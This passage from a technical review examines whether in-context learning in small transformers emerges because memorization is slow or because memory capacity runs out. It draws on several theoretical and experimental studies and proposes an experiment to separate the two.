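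For example, if $c_1$ falls exponentially from 1/2 with a time constant $T$, then $I_K(\infty) = T$. With $N = 100$ and $\beta_0 = 0$, the left side is 251. In-context learning appears at time 289 if $T$ is 1,000, at time 542 if $T$ is 300, and never if $T$ is 200. Small differences in the starting weights can therefore decide the outcome near the threshold. In about 250 runs with different random seeds and $K$ close to the threshold, networks mostly acquired in-context learning early or not at all.

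To find how memorization time depends on $K$, Nguyen and Reddy trained the feed-forward layers alone. They found a scaling law, $I_K(\infty) \propto K^{\nu}$ with $\nu \approx 0.7$, so doubling the number of items multiplies the time by about 1.6. Combining it with the condition above gives the threshold

$$K^* \propto N^{1/\nu}\, e^{-\beta_0/\nu}$$

### Evidence against a capacity limit

The same experiment is the most direct evidence against a capacity limit in this network. With 500 to 50,000 items, errors fell fast enough for $I_K(\infty)$ to be finite, which means the feed-forward layers would eventually memorize the data. Nguyen and Reddy report near-perfect memorization for up to 10,000 items, which is about the threshold, so the conclusion for larger sets relies more on extrapolating the curves. But the storage needed is small, because the feed-forward layers have at least about 300,000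 weights. Storing 10,000 random labels therefore takes at most about 0.03 bits per weight, compared with 2 bits for the best perceptron.

The effect of prompt length also supports the race explanation. The scaling law predicts that the threshold grows with prompt length $N$ as $N^{1.43}$, and the measured exponent in the full one-layer transformer was 1.41. Doubling the prompt length therefore raises the threshold about 2.7-fold. A pure capacity limit would not explain this increase, because the network has the same number of labels to store.

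In another test, Nguyen and Reddy gave every prompt equal numbers of plus and minus labels. This greatly raised the threshold, again without changing the number of labels to memorize. In ordinary prompts, the more common label is slightly more likely to be correct, which pushes $w$ in the direction that leads to in-context learning. Balanced prompts remove this push, so more networks fail to learn in context.

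These results do not rule out capacity limits in other networks, as Nguyen and Reddy acknowledge. If the feed-forward layers could never memorize all the items, $I_K(\infty)$ would be infinite and in-context learning would always appear eventually. $I_K(\infty)$ could also be infinite without a capacity limit, for example when many items are so rare that the network never memorizes them during training. The assumption of separate circuits is also easier to defend for a one-layer network than for a large language model.

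### A speed threshold and a capacity threshold

Speed and capacity can both matter, at different levels of task diversity. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from $K$ random Markov chains. Each chain has 10 states and a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to the next. Early in training, the network uses only how often each state occurs. To predict well, it then has to use pairs of neighbouring states, which it can do in two ways.

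The network generalizes by forming an induction head and estimating the probabilities from the sequence. To memorize, it stores the $K$ tables and uses the sequence to identify the right one. The memorizing circuit averages information about pairs of states into a single "task vector", which the second feed-forward layer decodes into a prediction. When Gibson and colleagues replaced one sequence's task vector with one from another chain's sequence, the network's predictions followed the other chain's table.

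They describe three outcomes:

| Number of chains | Course of training |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | The network memorizes without generalizing to new chains |
| About 94 to 7,000 | The network generalizes first and memorizes later |
| More than about 7,000 | The network generalizes and apparently never switches to memorization |

The evidence that learning speed sets the threshold at 94 chains is strong. The induction head takes about the same time to form for any number of chains above the threshold, while memorization slows as the number of chains grows. Gibson and colleagues slowed the induction head's formation by reducing the gradient for attention to the previous state in the first layer, and the threshold roughly doubled. This changed neither the data nor the architecture, so it could not have changed how much the network could store. They also sped up memorization by giving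 the second feed-forward layer the chain's identity, which raised the threshold about tenfold. This evidence is less clear, because the network no longer had to identify the chain and so had an easier problem.

A theory of a simplified transformer explains why the induction head forms reliably. In the random chains, the next state is slightly more likely than usual to match the state before the current one. This statistical bias encourages attention to the previous position, and a second bias encourages the matching step. When Gibson and colleagues removed the first bias by resampling the second-to-last state, attention to the previous position grew in proportion to $t^2$ instead of $t$ early in training, as the theory predicts.

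The threshold at 7,000 is less certain because a network that has not memorized by the end of a run might still do so with more training. Gibson and colleagues measured how long each network generalized before its training loss fell below the lowest level possible without memorization. This time grew roughly as $(7{,}000 - K)^{-2}$, where $K$ is the number of chains, so it would be about 12 times as long for 6,000 chains as for 3,500. They also estimated what share of the chains a fully trained network would memorize. This share began to fall at about 256 chains and would reach zero at about 5,000.

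To test whether capacity explains this threshold, Gibson and colleagues built a reduced model with only the memorizing circuit. The highest number of chains at which memorization still helped grew roughly exponentially with the dimension of the task vector, up to the 100 dimensions needed to hold a whole table. Removing one of the two hidden layers that decode the vector cut this number by a factor of ten, while adding a layer to the part that builds the vector barely changed it. They conclude that the main bottleneck is turning task vectors into predictions. However, removing a layer can slow learning as well as reduce capacity, and they varied the vector's dimension and the number of layers only in the reduced model.

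A rough calculation gives some support to their account. Each table contains 90 independent numbers, so 94 chains require 8,460 numbers and 7,000 chains require 630,000. Two transformer layers with 64-dimensional token vectors and feed-forward layers of the usual fourfold width have about 98,000 weights. At 3.6 bits per parameter, they could store an ample 42 bits for each number at the lower threshold but only 0.56 bits at the upper one. However, the 3.6-bit estimate comes from a different task.

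Between 94 and about 256 chains, then, in-context learning appears in networks that can memorize every chain and later do, so limited capacity does not cause it to appear there. Capacity seems to matter later, by determining whether memorization can replace in-context learning.

The reduced model comes closer to the original hypothesis. It has no induction head, but with a large enough task vector it changes from memorizing to generalizing as the number of chains grows. This happens because the decoder begins to read the transition probabilities from the task vector instead of recalling a stored table, so the change does not depend on a separate generalizing circuit being learned faster than a memorizing one. In the full transformer, however, generalization comes from the induction head.

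### A transition without a race

Exact results for linear attention show that a transition can occur even when learning speed has no effect. In *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025) reduce the layer to a single trainable matrix and calculate the matrix that minimizes the training loss plus a small penalty on large weights, so the solution does not depend on the course of training. They measure how much the network relies on the rules it saw in training by subtracting its error on those rules from its error on new ones.

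For $k$ training rules with $d$ coordinates, let $\kappa = k/d$. With long prompts and plentiful training data, the difference is

$$g = \begin{cases} (1-\kappa)\left(1 + \dfrac{\rho}{1+\rho}\,c\right) & \kappa < 1 \\ 0 & \kappa > 1 \end{cases}$$

where $\rho$ is the noise variance and $c$ depends on the amount of training data relative to the length of the prompts. With 100 coordinates and no noise, the difference is 0.5 for 50 rules, which is half the variance of the labels, and it reaches zero at 100 rules.

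A geometric explanation fits this formula. Fifty rules span only 50 of the 100 dimensions, so on average half of a new rule lies outside the dimensions the network has seen. Without noise, the difference equals this missing share, $1 - \kappa$, which reaches zero once the rules span every dimension. The matrix has learned which directions the rules use, much like the network of Hill and colleagues that failed on rules from unfamiliar dimensions. It has not stored a list of rules, and one fixed matrix could not compute the memorizing predictor's weighted average. The transition therefore reflects what the model can represent and which directions the data cover, and is not evidence that the model's memory is full.

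Some steps in the derivation are heuristic, but simulations agree with the predictions. Lu and colleagues also found a similar transition in a two-layer softmax transformer, slightly below one rule per dimension. But the threshold is not the same in every model. Another two-layer transformer, trained on rules with 8 coordinates, changed from memorization to ridge regression between 128 and 362 rules, or 16 to 45 per dimension.

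A smaller difference in performance between new and familiar tasks can also have several causes. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares a learner with fixed features to one that learns its features. More task diversity narrowed the difference for both. The learner with fixed features got better at new tasks but worse at the training tasks, while the feature learner mainly improved on new tasks. The total number of prompts was constant, so more tasks also meant fewer prompts per task, which makes memorization harder even with unlimited storage.

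### Networks that generalize first and memorize later

Testing a network only at the end of training can miss an earlier stage of in-context learning and make it seem that the network memorized from the start. The transformer with 8-coordinate rules comes from *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), which followed networks throughout training. With 16 to 128 rules, the error on new rules first fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose as the network specialized in its training rules. Bai and Huang report a related pattern in their solvable model, where the test loss rises during training when there are few tasks and falls steadily when there are many.

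In the model of Nguyen and Reddy, in-context learning fades because of weight decay on the attention head. Once the ability has appeared, its strength $w$ settles where

$$w\, e^{w} = \frac{c_3}{\lambda}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay; $c_3$ starts near 1 and falls as the feed-forward layers memorize. With $\lambda = 0.001$, $w$ is about 5.2 when $c_3$ is 1 and 0.57 when $c_3$ is 0.001. Without weight decay, $w$ keeps growing and in-context learning does not fade. Memorization must also succeed for $w$ to shrink, so a network with too little capacity to memorize would keep its in-context learning.

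Carroll and colleagues offer a more general explanation based on complexity, which they measure with the local learning coefficient. In Bayesian statistics, the preferred solution after $n$ samples is approximately the one with the smallest value of

$$n\,\ell + \lambda \log n$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $\lambda$ now stands for the coefficient. Suppose memorization lowers the loss by 0.01 but raises the coefficient by 50. The simpler ridge solution is then preferred up to about 55,000 samples. If the advantage in loss is only 0.005, the switch comes at about 117,000. More training rules make memorization more complex and reduce its advantage, so the switch comes later.

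The measurements fit this trend, but the theory describes Bayesian inference, not gradient descent. It also predicts that networks always end up memorizing, whereas those trained on 362 or more rules stayed with ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues consider limited capacity, too little training, and networks losing their ability to change late in training as possible reasons, but reach no firm conclusion. Smaller networks had slightly lower thresholds, which suggests that capacity plays some role. But the main network has 2.65 million parameters, and 362 rules stored as 32-bit numbers would take up less than 2% of its capacity, assuming 2 bits per parameter. If capacity is the limit, the difficulty is probably in computing with that many rules rather than storing them.

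### Separating capacity from learning speed

The most relevant experiment varies the width of the feed-forward layers. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found that wider layers raised the task diversity at which networks switch from memorizing to generalizing, as the capacity hypothesis predicts. But networks with wider layers can also memorize faster, which would have the same effect. Wurgaft and colleagues attribute the result to a weaker bias toward simple solutions in larger networks.

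A decisive test would vary storage capacity while holding fixed how quickly a network memorizes a small set of tasks and how quickly it acquires in-context learning when every prompt has a new task. A researcher could train networks of several widths and adjust the learning rates of their parts until both speeds matched across all the networks. Doubling the capacity should then roughly double the threshold if capacity sets it, and leave it unchanged if learning speed sets it.

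The speeds can be matched only on a small set of tasks, because memorization slows as a network approaches its capacity, as it does in the perceptron. This slowing would be a consequence of limited capacity, so a test that removed it would also remove part of the effect it was meant to measure.

Recording stored bits in the same runs would help to distinguish the two cases. The researcher could measure how much better each network predicts data from the training tasks than a network trained on unlimited tasks does, and count the difference as memorized information. Under the capacity hypothesis, in-context learning should appear when this amount nears the network's maximum, which could be measured in a separate experiment with random data. If it appears while most of the capacity is unused, that would be evidence against the hypothesis.

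Spectra would help show what the network is learning at that point. Learning a first mode and storing unrelated associations can change the evenness of a spectrum in opposite directions, so the order of the changes could indicate whether a network fills its memory before it starts learning a general rule. The bit count would still be needed, because a full linear memory can have the same spectrum as a random matrix.

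Nobody appears to have run this experiment. Gibson and colleagues changed learning speed without changing capacity. They varied capacity only in their reduced model, and they did not match learning speeds when they did so. Nguyen and Reddy measured how long memorization takes, but not how many bits the network had stored when in-context learning appeared. Mainali and Teixeira tracked spectra at the onset of in-context learning but did not measure stored information.
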